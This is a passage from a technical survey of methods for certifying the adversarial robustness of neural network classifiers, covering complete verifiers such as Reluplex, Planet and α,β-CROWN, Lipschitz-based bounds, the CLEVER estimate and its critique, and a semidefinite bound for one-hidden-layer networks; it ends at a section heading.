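Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on 45 networks from ACAS Xu, a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers. It takes five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft, and chooses one of five instructions for its own aircraft. Reluplex solved all eight simple queries in a test with a four-hour limit, taking at most 93 seconds on each. The integer-programming solver Gurobi solved three, and the best SMT solvers solved two each.

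Realistic properties took longer. The team proved that 42 networks never report "clear of conflict" in a certain range of encounters with an intruder directly ahead, which took about 11 minutes per network. Another property took over two and a half hours for each of 41 networks and timed out on the other four. An 11-hour search found an input on which a network disagreed with the lookup table it was meant to replace. Splitting on about a tenth of the ReLUs was often enough to decide all the others.

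They also checked one network's robustness at five test points, using L-infinity balls of five sizes. At one point, the proof took 6 seconds for a ball of size 0.01, 221 seconds at 0.025, 1,331 seconds at 0.05 and 14,560 seconds (about four hours) at 0.1. In a larger ball, more units' inputs can change sign, so fewer units can be fixed as active or inactive in advance. These networks take only five numbers as input, while an MNIST digit has 784 pixels.

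### Planet and layer-by-layer search

Ehlers (2017) presented a different verification tool, Planet, in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*. A satisfiability solver, which searches for true/false assignments that satisfy a formula, proposes on/off states for some of the units. A linear program then checks whether any input is consistent with those states, using a linear approximation for the undecided units. If none is, Planet finds a small set of states that already conflict and rules out that combination. It also infers states that follow from those already chosen. Unlike Reluplex, Planet directly supports max-pooling units, which output the largest of several inputs and are common in image classifiers.

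Ehlers tried Planet on an MNIST network with 1,341 nodes and 95% accuracy. For one image of a 3, with the pixels near the border held fixed, it proved in under two minutes that no change of up to 8% per pixel could turn the label into a 4. At 12%, it ran for four hours without an answer. When the limit instead applied to differences between neighbouring pixels, which allowed only smooth smudges, the proof took nine minutes. These runs tested one wrong label for one image, whereas measuring robust accuracy requires testing nine wrong labels for each of thousands of images.

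On 500 vehicle-collision queries, Gurobi was impractically slow until Ehlers added Planet's linear approximation to its input. It was then slightly faster than Planet in most cases. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) notes that this approximation is tighter than Reluplex's, although Planet has no rule for choosing which unit to split on next.

Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues aimed to verify much larger networks in *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2016). Their method replaces the region around an image with a finite set of points, searches that set exhaustively, and carries the analysis through the network layer by layer. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) credits it with guaranteeing to find any misclassification that exists and with scaling to VGG16, a large image classifier. But Katz and colleagues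 object that finding no misclassification among the points doesn't rule one out between them unless the finite set represents the whole region, and Tjeng and colleagues class the method as incomplete. The search also grows exponentially with the number of features, which Huang and colleagues call prohibitive for larger images.

### Integer programming with tighter bounds

Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess also published an integer-programming verifier in 2017, as did Lomuscio and Maganti. According to Tjeng and colleagues, both verifiers replaced the two separate bounds on a unit's input with a single number M, the larger of −l and u. The encoding is still exact when a is 0 or 1. But the solver lets a take fractional values and splits the problem when the resulting answer isn't good enough, and looser bounds make those fractional answers worse.

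Neither team had released its code, so Tjeng and colleagues made the same change in their own verifier to see how much slower it became. The average time per MNIST image rose from 3.5 seconds to 4,598 seconds. This is only indirect evidence about the earlier tools, but it leaves little doubt that tight bounds matter for speed.

Their verifier first computes each unit's bounds with interval arithmetic, its quickest method, which adds up the most extreme values that the unit's inputs could take, as if they varied independently. It then solves a linear program only for the units that this hasn't shown to be always on or always off. In one MNIST network with 48,064 ReLUs, an average of 312 remained undecided for each image.

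The number of undecided units predicts the running time much better than the size of the network does. Two MNIST networks had the same layout, with 4,804 ReLUs each. The one trained to have a good provable bound averaged 121 undecided units and 3.5 seconds per image, while the one trained on adversarial examples averaged 546 undecided units and 136 seconds.

The next table gives error rates, so lower is better. A single figure under "true error" means the verifier reached an answer for every test image, and a range means it hit its 20-minute limit on some.

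| Network | Attack size (L-infinity) | Error under projected gradient descent | True error | Earlier certified limit | Average time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, trained for a provable bound | 0.1 | 4.11% | 4.38% | 5.82% | 3.5 s |
| MNIST, same layout and method, trained for larger attacks | 0.4 | 39.22% | 48.98% | 62.49% | 5.1 s |
| MNIST, adversarially trained, 400 ReLUs | 0.1 | 9.03% | 9.74% | 15.41% | 3.7 s |
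| MNIST, adversarially trained, 4,804 ReLUs | 0.1 | 4.10% | 4.21–7.21% | None | 136 s |
| MNIST, Raghunathan and colleagues | 0.1 | 11.51% | 14.36–30.81% | 34.77% | 312 s |
| CIFAR-10, trained for a provable bound, 107,496 units | 8/255 | 76.52% | 77.29–77.60% | 78.52% | 15 s |

The first row gives the first exact robust accuracy computed for an MNIST classifier under L-infinity attacks. In the fifth row, the range for the robust accuracy of Raghunathan and colleagues' network narrows from 65–95.8% to 69–86%. Raghunathan and colleagues' method still certified 372 images on which the exact verifier ran out of time.

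The 107,496-unit network was far larger than any that a complete verifier had handled before. The verifier could handle it because the network's training had made it easy to bound, but that training also severely reduced its accuracy. The network misclassifies 73% of clean images. The result comes from a revised version of the paper that uses networks published in 2018, so it is not clearly earlier than PixelDP.

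### What an attack misses

Researchers can also use exact verification to evaluate attacks. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) used Reluplex to find the closest possible adversarial example and compared it with the one the Carlini-Wagner attack had found.

Their MNIST network had three layers of 24 units and 97% accuracy. They took ten images and targeted each of the nine wrong labels for every image, giving 90 cases. In each case they ran the attack first, then used Reluplex to check whether any adversarial example lay within a smaller distance, and kept narrowing the range until they knew the minimum distance to within 0.001.

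In the L-infinity norm, Reluplex finished 38 of the 90 cases. The attack's examples lay at an average distance of 0.042 and the true minimum averaged 0.038, an improvement of about 12%. The attack therefore came close to the minimum on average, but in many cases the true minimum was 30% or 40% closer. The attack had followed the gradient to a local minimum and missed a better one. Starting from random points near the image did little to help, but after a small step towards the true minimum, gradient descent found it.

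Carlini and colleagues then trained a second copy of the network using Mądry and colleagues' method of adversarial training. Reluplex finished 35 cases for both copies, and in those the average distance to the nearest adversarial example rose from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. (The paper reports this ratio as a 423% improvement, but the increase is 323%.) In 7 of the 35 cases, the nearest adversarial example was closer after adversarial training, by 12.8% on average.

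These results address Raghunathan and colleagues' worry that adversarial training might produce networks that are hard to attack without being robust. If that had happened here, the attack would have overestimated the true minimum distance by more on the adversarially trained network, but it did so by about 12% on both networks. So for these images and this tiny network, adversarial training moved the closest adversarial examples farther away, and no future attack can change that. The 35 cases aren't a random sample, because they are the ones Reluplex could finish. Over all 90 cases, the closest known examples were at an average distance of 0.061 without adversarial training and 0.203 with it, a factor of 3.3, but for the unfinished cases those distances are only upper limits.

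Tjeng and colleagues found that projected gradient descent came close to exact verification at small attack sizes. On the adversarially trained network with 400 ReLUs, it missed adversarial examples for only 0.7% of the test images. At an attack size of 0.4, on a network trained for a provable robustness bound, it missed them for nearly 10%. The upper bound on robust accuracy from a strong attack can therefore be close to the true value or nearly ten percentage points above it.

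### Why nobody trained this way

Training on the exact worst cases that a complete verifier can find would take too long. At 3.5 seconds per image, one pass over the 60,000 MNIST training images would take about 59 hours on the eight-processor machine that Tjeng and colleagues used, and that rate is for a network already trained to be easy to verify. An adversarially trained network with the same layout took 136 seconds per image, so one pass would take 94 days. Training takes many passes, and each update changes the weights, so earlier proofs no longer apply. More processors would help, since each image is a separate problem, but not nearly enough for CIFAR-10 at a useful accuracy.

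Exact verification is more practical for evaluation than for training, because the weights stay fixed and each test image needs only one answer. The first network in the table took about ten hours for all 10,000 test images, roughly as long as it takes to train such a network on one graphics processor. Training methods instead use an attack or a provable bound, which are much quicker. Tjeng and colleagues propose the exact verifier as a final check on images that the attack can't break and the bound can't certify.

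### Proofs about real numbers, networks in floating point

One objection to all of these proofs is that they assume the network computes with exact real numbers, while an actual network runs in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds results.

A proof that the real-number margin is positive doesn't quite cover the program that runs, because the program rounds its calculations. For example, in exact arithmetic the margin (100,000,000 + x) − 100,000,000 − 0.5 is 0.5 at x = 1, so the classification is correct. In 32-bit arithmetic, the sum in brackets rounds back to 100,000,000 and the computed margin is −0.5. Trained networks rarely contain such extreme numbers, and the rounding errors are normally tiny.

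The verifiers are also subject to rounding error. Katz and colleagues used floating point in Reluplex because exact arithmetic would have made it at least ten times slower. They measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and recomputed their equations from the originals if it exceeded 10⁻⁶. They say this raises confidence but does not guarantee a correct answer. Carlini and colleagues used the same implementation, so their "provably" minimal distances are not guaranteed either. Ehlers used a safety margin of 0.0001 when comparing values and saw no disagreement between Planet and Yices, an SMT solver that calculates exactly.

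For most images these precautions are probably enough. An error of a millionth matters only if the margin is about that small, and a user can set the verifier to prove a margin of 0.001 instead of 0. For a strict guarantee, a second program can redo the final steps in exact arithmetic or check a written-out proof. Katz and colleagues listed both as future work. Neither covers rounding in the deployed network, because the model being verified would have to include that rounding.

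The problem is still unresolved, and it affects how researchers score verifiers. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, explain that earlier rounds accepted counterexamples that violated the constraints by a small tolerance. One tool could then prove a property while another produced a counterexample to it, and both could count as correct. In 2026 the organisers required the input to satisfy its limits exactly and ran every counterexample through one fixed version of the software. If the output met its constraints only to within 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample got its points, but the result didn't count against tools that had claimed a proof. They concede that no rule of this kind can settle borderline cases independently of the software that runs the network.

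### What complete verifiers handle now

The competition has run every year since 2020. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report eight teams and 25 sets of problems. Thirteen tools took part in 2026. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and running out of time scores zero.

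α,β-CROWN (alpha-beta-CROWN), developed mainly at the University of Illinois, came first in 2026. Its basic plan is still to split only when necessary. It starts by passing linear bounds through the network on a graphics processor and tuning them by gradient ascent to make them as tight as possible. If the resulting lower bound on the margin is positive, the proof is finished. Otherwise it splits a unit into its on and off cases, adds that information to the bounds, and tries again on each half. Bounding a case this way is much cheaper than solving a linear program for it. For smaller networks it also uses a mixed-integer program, with its own tight bounds on each unit.

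The 2026 problems still included the ACAS Xu networks that took Reluplex hours, along with classifiers for CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet), VGG16, and a vision transformer, a type of network that isn't built only from linear pieces. α,β-CROWN entered every category. The time limits for each set of problems could total at most six hours, which allows 3.6 minutes per query in a set of 100. Networks in the competition can be hard to verify, and Ladner and colleagues still describe neural network verification as an open problem.

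## Bounds from how fast a network's output can change

A complete verifier is slow because it may have to split the problem repeatedly into cases where a ReLU is on or off. A much quicker kind of proof avoids this by using a single number, the Lipschitz constant, which is the largest ratio between a change in a function's output and the change in its input. If the margin is large and the scores can change only slowly, a small perturbation can't change the label. This works for networks of any size, but for an ordinary deep network it usually rules out only attacks that are far too small to matter.

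### Dividing the margin by the Lipschitz constant

Suppose a network assigns an image x to class c. For every other class j, let g(x) be the score of c minus the score of j. If g has Lipschitz constant K in the L2 norm, then for any perturbation δ

g(x + δ) ≥ g(x) − K · ‖δ‖₂

The right-hand side is positive whenever ‖δ‖₂ is less than g(x) / K. So if the bound K holds for every class j, no L2 change smaller than margin / K can alter the label. With a margin of 3 and K = 2, the certified radius is 1.5.

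Only the ratio matters, so scaling up every score, as defensive distillation roughly did, leaves the radius as it was.

For a smooth or piecewise linear function, K is the gradient's maximum length over all inputs. This length is the L2 norm for an L2 attacker and, as with the linear classifier, the L1 norm (the sum of the absolute slopes) for an L-infinity attacker.

The Lipschitz constant of a deep network, the most it can stretch the distance between two inputs, is hard to compute, but Szegedy and colleagues had already described an easy upper bound in 2013. If one layer can stretch distances by a factor of at most 3 and the next by at most 4, the two together can stretch them by at most 12. A linear layer can stretch an L2 distance by at most its spectral norm, the largest singular value of its weight matrix. ReLU and max-pooling never increase distances, so the product of the spectral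 norms bounds the Lipschitz constant of the whole network. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, gives the same bound.

Szegedy and colleagues calculated these norms for AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier. Its five convolutional layers had bounds of 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11, and its three fully connected layers had bounds of 3.12, 4 and 4. Each bound is small, but their product is about 790,000, excluding the normalisation layers, which can add further factors. Moving from the whole list of scores to the difference between two of them multiplies the bound by √2, which brings K to about 1.1 million. An image with a margin of 10 would then have a certified radius of about 0.000009. If pixels run from 0 to 1, changing one colour value by a single step out of 255 changes it by about 0.0039, more than 400 times that radius.

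As Szegedy and colleagues pointed out, such a large bound doesn't imply that any adversarial examples exist.

### Why the product grows loose

A layer's spectral norm is the most it can stretch any change in its input, and the product of these norms is a tight bound only if the directions of greatest stretch line up from layer to layer. Suppose one layer doubles the first of two inputs and halves the second, and the next layer halves the first and doubles the second. Each layer has spectral norm 2, so the product is 4. But together the layers return positive inputs unchanged, so the true Lipschitz constant on those inputs is 1. After ten such pairs, the product is 4¹⁰, over a million, while the true constant is still 1.

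Real layers don't cancel so neatly, but the direction one layer stretches most is rarely the one the next layer stretches most. ReLUs that are off also remove part of the signal, and the product of the layers' norms doesn't account for this. *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2018) notes that a ReLU network's true Lipschitz constant is the largest norm among its linear pieces. The product is only an upper limit on that constant.

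The two-input network from the start of the report is shallow enough for the product to be exact. Its first layer computes x1 + x2 and x1 − x2, which stretches every input by a factor of √2, so (1, 0), for example, becomes (1, 1). Its last layer subtracts both hidden units from c, so its weights are −1 and −1, and their L2 length is also √2. The product is 2, and the margin changes at this rate where both units are on, because there it equals c − 2x1. With c = 2.5, the certified L2 radius at (0, 0) is 1.25, and no larger radius would be correct, because the margin at (1.25, 0) is 0.

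The attack size in that example, however, was 1 in the L-infinity norm. The corners of the square are at an L2 distance of √2, about 1.41, from the centre, so an L2 certificate has to cover a ball of radius 1.41. The resulting bound on the fall in the margin is 2 × 1.41 = 2.83, whereas exact verification gave 2. The L2 bound is enough to prove the network robust when c = 3 but not when c = 2.5, although the network is robust in both cases.

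Multiplying the layers' norms in L-infinity is worse still. A layer's norm is then the largest sum of absolute weights in any row, which is 2 for both layers, so the bound on the fall is 4. Bounding the gradient of the whole network at once gives the exact answer, because its L1 length is 2 on every piece where it isn't zero. (Raghunathan and colleagues bound this L1 length with a semidefinite program, for networks with one hidden layer.)

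An L-infinity ball of size ε around an input with d values fits inside an L2 ball only if the L2 ball has a radius of at least ε√d, so the L2 radius needed to guarantee L-infinity robustness grows with d. For MNIST at ε = 0.1, that radius is 2.8. Carlini and Wagner's attack fooled an ordinary network at an average L2 distance of 1.76, well below 2.8, so no correct L2 certificate could reach the required radius for most of that network's images.

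### A local bound

A good classifier ought to be nearly flat around typical images and steep only between classes. Its global Lipschitz constant reflects the steep parts, even for an image that is nowhere near them. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, therefore measured steepness only within a ball around the image. Let K(R) be the greatest length of the gradient of g within distance R of x. Then no change smaller than

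min( R, g(x) / K(R) )

can make class j overtake class c. The proof follows the straight line from x to x + δ. The change in g is the sum of the slopes along that line, and none of them exceeds K(R) times the length of the step, provided the line stays inside the ball. That proviso is why R itself caps the result.

Any R may be used, so the user can pick the one that gives the largest radius. Suppose the margin is 1 and the steepest slope is 2 within distance 0.1, 3 within distance 0.3, and 10 within distance 1. Setting R to 0.1, 0.3 and 1 certifies radii of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1 respectively, so 0.3 is the best of the three. Hein and Andriushchenko searched for the best R by repeated halving, and took the smallest radius over all wrong classes j. For a linear classifier, the slope is the same everywhere and the bound is exact.

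K(R), or even a safe upper limit on it, is difficult to compute. Hein and Andriushchenko derived an upper limit for two kinds of model. One was a network with a single hidden layer and softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, because their theorem requires a continuous gradient. The slope of softplus rises steadily from 0 to 1, and within the ball a hidden unit's input can change by at most R times the length of its weight vector. Each unit therefore has a lowest and a highest possible slope within the ball. They wrote the squared length of the gradient as a sum over pairs of hidden units, then used the highest slopes for positive terms and the lowest for negative ones. The method could in principle cover more layers, but the amount of computation grows rapidly because almost every path through the network has to be handled separately.

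The other kind was a kernel method, which scores an image by its similarity to each training image. They bounded the contribution of every pair of training images separately, which they called "quite pessimistic".

On networks with 1,024 hidden units, the local bound was always better than the global one. The average improvement ranged from a factor of about 1.4, for an MNIST network trained without regularisation, to nearly 8, for a CIFAR-10 network trained with dropout. Because global constants already gave such poor bounds with one hidden layer, Hein and Andriushchenko concluded that they would be too coarse to be useful for deep networks.

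They also turned the theorem into a training method. Cross-Lipschitz regularisation adds a penalty to the loss, equal to the average over training images x and pairs of classes l and m of

‖∇f_l(x) − ∇f_m(x)‖²

where f_l(x) is the score of class l. The penalty flattens the differences between scores, and ordinary training already enlarges the margin, so together they push up the ratio that the certificate depends on. It leaves the individual scores free to vary, as long as they vary together, because this never changes the label. But it measures gradients only at the training images themselves and not throughout the balls around them, so it doesn't guarantee anything on its own.

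On MNIST, a kernel classifier trained with the penalty had a test error of 1.44%. Hein and Andriushchenko found adversarial examples for it at an average L2 distance of 3.12, about seventy times the average certified radius of 0.045. The penalty made attacks harder but slightly reduced the certified radius, since with standard regularisation the distance was 1.91 and the radius 0.058. Hein and Andriushchenko attributed the low guarantees for kernel methods to the looseness of the bound.

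The bounds for the one-hidden-layer networks were closer to the size of the perturbations that attacks found. The penalty raised both the certified radius and the distance to adversarial examples on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 the certified radius was not clearly better. Changing the prediction of a 32-layer network trained with the penalty took perturbations two to three times larger than for networks trained with weight decay or dropout, but its accuracy was slightly lower and training took ten times as long. The paper tested this network only with attacks and gave no certificate for it. It described tight lower bounds for deep networks as a major open problem.

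### Constraining every layer: Parseval networks

A designer can also stop the product from growing by training every layer to have a spectral norm of about 1. *Parseval Networks* (Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues, 2017) does this by keeping the rows of each weight matrix nearly orthonormal, meaning at right angles to one another and of length 1. Limiting the length of the rows alone would not be enough, because a matrix with two identical rows of length 1 has a spectral norm of √2. An ordinary residual network adds the outputs of several layers, which can also increase distances, so a Parseval network takes a weighted average instead.

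After each ordinary training step, they applied a correction to the weight matrix W:

W ← (1 + β)W − βWWᵀW

where β is a small positive number. The correction changes each singular value s to (1 + β)s − βs³, which is closer to 1. With β = 0.1, a singular value of 1.2 becomes 1.147 and one of 0.5 becomes 0.538. Repeating the correction until every singular value reached 1 would have been expensive, so Cisse and colleagues applied it once per training step, optionally to a random selection of rows.

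The constraint therefore holds only approximately, and small errors multiply across layers. If 30 layers each had a spectral norm of 1.05, the product would be 4.3. Cisse and colleagues did not constrain the last layer. They used weight decay there instead, which penalises large weights but sets no fixed limit on their size.

"Parseval Networks" proved that attacks of size ε can raise a network's average loss by at most ε times the product of the Lipschitz constants of the network and the loss function. The paper used this bound to justify keeping the network's Lipschitz constant small during training, not to certify predictions on particular images. As evidence of robustness, it reported that the networks did better than ordinary ones on adversarial examples, with comparable accuracy on clean images. Best-effort defences had relied on the same kind of evidence, although Parseval networks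 also had a plausible mechanism for robustness. Anyone could have certified a Parseval network by measuring its layers' actual norms after training and dividing each image's margin by their product. PixelDP later used the correction step from Parseval training to limit how strongly the layers before its noise respond to a change in the image.

### Working back through the layers

In *Lower bounds on the robustness to adversarial perturbations*, Peck, Roels and colleagues (2017) derived lower limits on the size of any perturbation that changes the label a network assigns. They obtained a bound for each type of layer and combined these bounds across the network. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 they found no adversarial example smaller than their bounds allowed, as expected if the proof is correct.

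But the bounds were very low. In NIPS's public reviews of the paper (2017), a reviewer complained that the changes made by the fast gradient sign method were several orders of magnitude larger than the bounds. The reviewer suggested that the bounds might be too loose, or that the attack might be finding examples much farther away than necessary. Both are probably true to some extent, since a one-step attack isn't designed to find the closest example. But better attacks usually shorten the distance by a modest factor, not by hundreds or thousands, so most of the gap must come from the bounds. Combining layers one at a time has the same weakness as multiplying norms. If each of ten layers might stretch a change fivefold, the bound has to allow for an input change of about 0.0000001 growing to 1 at the output.

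### CLEVER: estimating the local constant

By the end of 2017, Lipschitz certificates gave useful radii only for shallow models. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, proposed estimating the local constant instead of bounding it. Their score, CLEVER, starts from the same formula as Hein and Andriushchenko's, which they extended to ReLU networks. For an image x and a wrong class j, it works as follows:

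1. Pick 1,024 random points within distance 5 of x, compute the gradient of g at each, and keep the greatest length.
2. Repeat this 500 times, to get 500 maxima.
3. Fit a probability distribution to the maxima and read off its upper limit, which serves as the estimate of K.
4. Divide g(x) by that estimate. If the result is more than 5, use 5.

Step 3 is needed because the steepest sampled point is almost certainly not the steepest point in the ball. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, offers a way to extrapolate. As a random sample grows, the distribution of its largest value, suitably rescaled, can approach only three families, and only the reverse Weibull has a finite upper limit. Gradients in a Lipschitz network have a maximum steepness, so Weng and colleagues fitted a reverse Weibull distribution and took its upper limit as the local Lipschitz constant.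 A standard statistical test showed no significant mismatch for nearly all their images.

The method needs nothing from a network except gradients, which any machine-learning library can compute. It never has to track bounds through the layers, so depth doesn't make the estimate looser in the way it does a product. The 512,000 gradients per image and wrong class are a lot of work, but the number stays the same however large the network is. Weng and colleagues could therefore run CLEVER on three full-size ImageNet classifiers. These are their results for 100 images with randomly chosen target classes, in the L2 norm:

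| Network | Average distance of Carlini-Wagner examples | Average CLEVER score | Images with a score above that attack's distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 0.603 | 0.439 | 2% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.647 | 0.299 | 2% |
| Inception-v3 | 0.595 | 0.466 | 23% |

The average scores are within about a factor of two of the attack's distances, much closer than earlier lower bounds were. But for 23% of the Inception-v3 images (last column), the attack found an adversarial example closer than the score, so the score was not a valid lower bound. Weng and colleagues noted that the attack's distance was only slightly below the score in these cases.

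On some smaller networks the error was large even on average, though no trick was used to mislead the estimate. When the target was the most likely wrong class, a CIFAR-10 network with one hidden layer had an average CLEVER score of 0.599, but the Carlini-Wagner attack found adversarial examples at an average distance of 0.262.

Random sampling works when steep regions take up a reasonable share of the ball. In the two-input network, the gradient has its full length of 2 in a quarter of the plane, so a few dozen samples would almost certainly include a point there. The ImageNet inputs that Weng and colleagues describe have 150,528 dimensions. In a space that large, an attacker following gradients can easily reach a steep region that takes up so little of the ball that half a million random points miss it. The fitted distribution extrapolates from the sampled points, so a good fit can't rule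 out a steeper region elsewhere.

### Goodfellow's objection and the reply

In April, Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, put the problem in a sentence: "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". He also gave a counterexample. Take an ordinary vulnerable network and round its inputs to 255 levels first:

h(x) = ceil(255x) / 255

This hardly affects the network's predictions, since digital images already have about that many levels. But the gradient is now zero almost everywhere, so every sample in step 1 is zero, as it would be for a constant network. CLEVER therefore gives the highest possible score, although the network is as vulnerable as before.

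Goodfellow replaced each jump in the staircase with a very steep ramp, to answer the possible objection that a function with jumps has no Lipschitz constant and so falls outside CLEVER's theory. The function is then Lipschitz, with an enormous constant, but sampling detects this only if a sample lands on a ramp. If the ramps take up one part in ten billion of each pixel's range, 512,000 samples around an MNIST image, each with 784 pixels, would miss every ramp about 96% of the time.

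He added that software rounds its arithmetic, so every function a computer evaluates is either constant or changes in small jumps. Saturated units can produce gradients of exactly zero even in a network with no deliberate defence. CLEVER gives no warning when this happens, so a user who gets a good score can't tell whether the network is robust or the estimate failed.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, replied in October that they had designed the score for people who can inspect the whole network, not for outsiders. Someone who knows about the rounding step can get past it with BPDA, as Athalye and colleagues had done with similar defences. They also argued that CLEVER avoids saturation in the final softmax by using the network's raw scores, and that sampling many points helps counter masking close to the image.

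The test used DenseNet-121, an ImageNet classifier. With random target classes, the average score was 0.356 for the plain network, 0.262 when the input's colour levels were first reduced, and 0.278 when the input was first JPEG-compressed. Neither step made the network look more robust when the score was computed with BPDA, whereas Goodfellow had predicted that such steps would do so without BPDA.

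They also introduced a second version of the score for networks with smooth activations. It uses the exact gradient at the image but still relies on sampling to estimate how fast that gradient can change nearby. On a CIFAR-10 network, the two versions gave similar averages for random targets, 0.049 and 0.036, while the attack's average distance was 0.264.

The reply deals with the staircase example but not with Goodfellow's objection, which concerned masking that the user doesn't know about. He had already allowed that a user who knows about a masking step could remove it and might then get reasonable estimates. BPDA, like an adaptive attack, requires someone to identify the offending layer first. And no change to the gradients could turn the estimate into a proof, as the Inception-v3 results had shown before the dispute began. CLEVER is useful as a diagnostic, because a score far below the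 best attack's distance may mean that a stronger attack exists, but it can't support a certified accuracy.

### Networks designed for the certificate

The alternative was to keep the guarantee and train networks for which a bound that is quick to compute is also reasonably tight. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) did this in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, posted in the same month as PixelDP. They used the relation between margins and Lipschitz constants to calculate certified radii quickly for many kinds of network, and to train networks with significantly larger radii. They reported non-trivial guarantees even for large networks.

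Later designs built the limit into the layers. If every linear layer preserves distances exactly, the product of the layers' constants can overestimate only a little. The pair of layers that doubled and halved its inputs could not occur, because neither layer could stretch anything. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) explains that preserving distances makes the product a meaningful certificate, and applies the idea to networks that label every pixel of an image. Most current designs express the weights through a formula that can produce only orthogonal matrices, which adds little computation to training.

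ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin (2025), in *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks*, constrain the whole network's constant instead of each layer's, which gives tighter bounds but normally requires a very large optimisation problem. They break that problem into small random pieces, and report competitive accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) presents the largest of these networks. Its ImageNet models have one to two billion parameters and a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Training updates the weights directly within the set of orthogonal matrices, an approach that Cisse and colleagues considered in 2017 but dismissed as computationally prohibitive. Hu and colleagues report the best certified accuracy so far on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and an improvement of up to 8% on ImageNet over earlier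 Lipschitz networks at an L2 attack size of 1.

Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) emphasise in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on ten years of such designs, that certifying an image takes a single forward pass. The Lipschitz constant is known in advance, so the user only has to read off the margin and divide. But an L2 attack size of 1 is small for a photograph. Spread evenly over 150,528 values, it changes each by about 0.0026, less than the 1/255 step between adjacent pixel values. An L-infinity attack of 8/255 on the same photograph can have an L2 length of about 12.

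## Training with a semidefinite bound for one hidden layer

L2 certificates were usually too small to cover an L-infinity ball around an image. In January 2018 Raghunathan and colleagues avoided this problem by bounding the effect of an L-infinity attack directly. Their method works for networks with one hidden layer, and the bound is fast enough to compute during training, so the network can learn weights that are easy to certify.

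### From the gradient to a quadratic problem

Let g(x) be the margin over one particular wrong class. Hein and Andriushchenko's argument about slopes also works for an attacker who can move each pixel by at most ε, with the L1 length of the gradient in place of the L2 length:

g(x + δ) ≥ g(x) − ε · (largest L1 length of the gradient in the ball)

This bound uses the steepest point in the whole ball around x, so bending the loss surface near x doesn't lower it, although the same bending can defeat the fast gradient sign method.

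Finding the steepest point is intractable in general, but the gradient of a network with one hidden layer has a simple form. Let W_ki be the weight from pixel i to hidden unit k, and let v_k be unit k's output weight for the correct class minus its weight for the wrong one. The slope with respect to pixel i is the sum over k of W_ki · v_k · s_k, where s_k is the slope of unit k's activation function. For a ReLU, s_k is 0 when the unit is off and 1 when it is on.

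The image affects the gradient only through these slopes. Raghunathan and colleagues therefore let every s_k take any value from 0 to 1, whether or not some image in the ball produces that combination. This can only loosen the bound. (A sigmoid's slope never exceeds ¼, so for sigmoid networks the bound is four times smaller.)

The L1 length can also be written as a maximum. The sum of the absolute values of some numbers is the largest total one can get by multiplying each of them by a factor t_i between −1 and 1 and adding up. The problem becomes:

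maximise the sum over i and k of t_i · W_ki · v_k · s_k, with each t_i in [−1, 1] and each s_k in [0, 1]

In the two-input network from the start of the report, the gradient is −(s1 + s2, s1 − s2), and its L1 length is twice the larger of s1 and s2. The maximum length is 2, which is also the most that an attack of size 1 can actually reduce the margin, so the bound is exact up to this point.

### From numbers to vectors

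This problem involves products of variables and resembles MAXCUT, the problem of dividing a graph's nodes into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. MAXCUT is NP-hard, but Goemans and Williamson published a good approximation in 1995, and Raghunathan and colleagues used the same approach.

First they rescaled the slopes so that every variable runs from −1 to 1, by writing s_k = (1 + r_k)/2. For the small network the quantity to maximise is then

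½ · (2t1 + t1r1 + t1r2 + t2r1 − t2r2)

(The minus sign in the gradient doesn't matter, because t1 and t2 can change sign.)

Next they replaced each variable, and the constant 1, with a vector of length at most 1, and each product with a dot product. Ordinary numbers are the special case in which all the vectors lie along one line, so this change can raise the maximum but can't lower it. The new problem is a semidefinite program, whose unknown is a matrix P of the dot products between all pairs of vectors. The only conditions are that P's diagonal entries are at most 1 and that P is positive semidefinite, which means that some set of vectors has these dot products. The problem is convex, so any local maximum is also the global maximum, and a standard solver can find it.

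For the small network, the best vectors lie in a plane:

- the constant and t1 become (1, 0)
- t2 becomes (0, 1)
- r1 becomes (0.71, 0.71)
- r2 becomes (0.71, −0.71)

The last four terms in the brackets then contribute 0.71 each, or 2.83 in total, whereas with ordinary numbers they add up to at most 2. The bound is ½ · (2 + 2√2) = 1 + √2, about 2.41.

With c = 2.5 the margin therefore can't fall below 0.09, which certifies the network at (0, 0). The product of spectral norms gave a bound of 2.83, which was too large to certify it. Using the Frobenius norm for the first layer gives a bound of 4. This norm is the square root of the sum of the squared weights in a matrix, and it is never smaller than the spectral norm. The semidefinite bound isn't exact either, since it fails to certify the network with c = 2.2, even though the network is still robust.

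(Anyone implementing the method should follow the paper's derivation and not its printed coefficient matrix. The matrix attaches the constant to the r variables instead of the t variables. The small network gives 2.41 either way, but in general only the derivation's version is a valid bound.)

### A bound that is valid before the solver finishes

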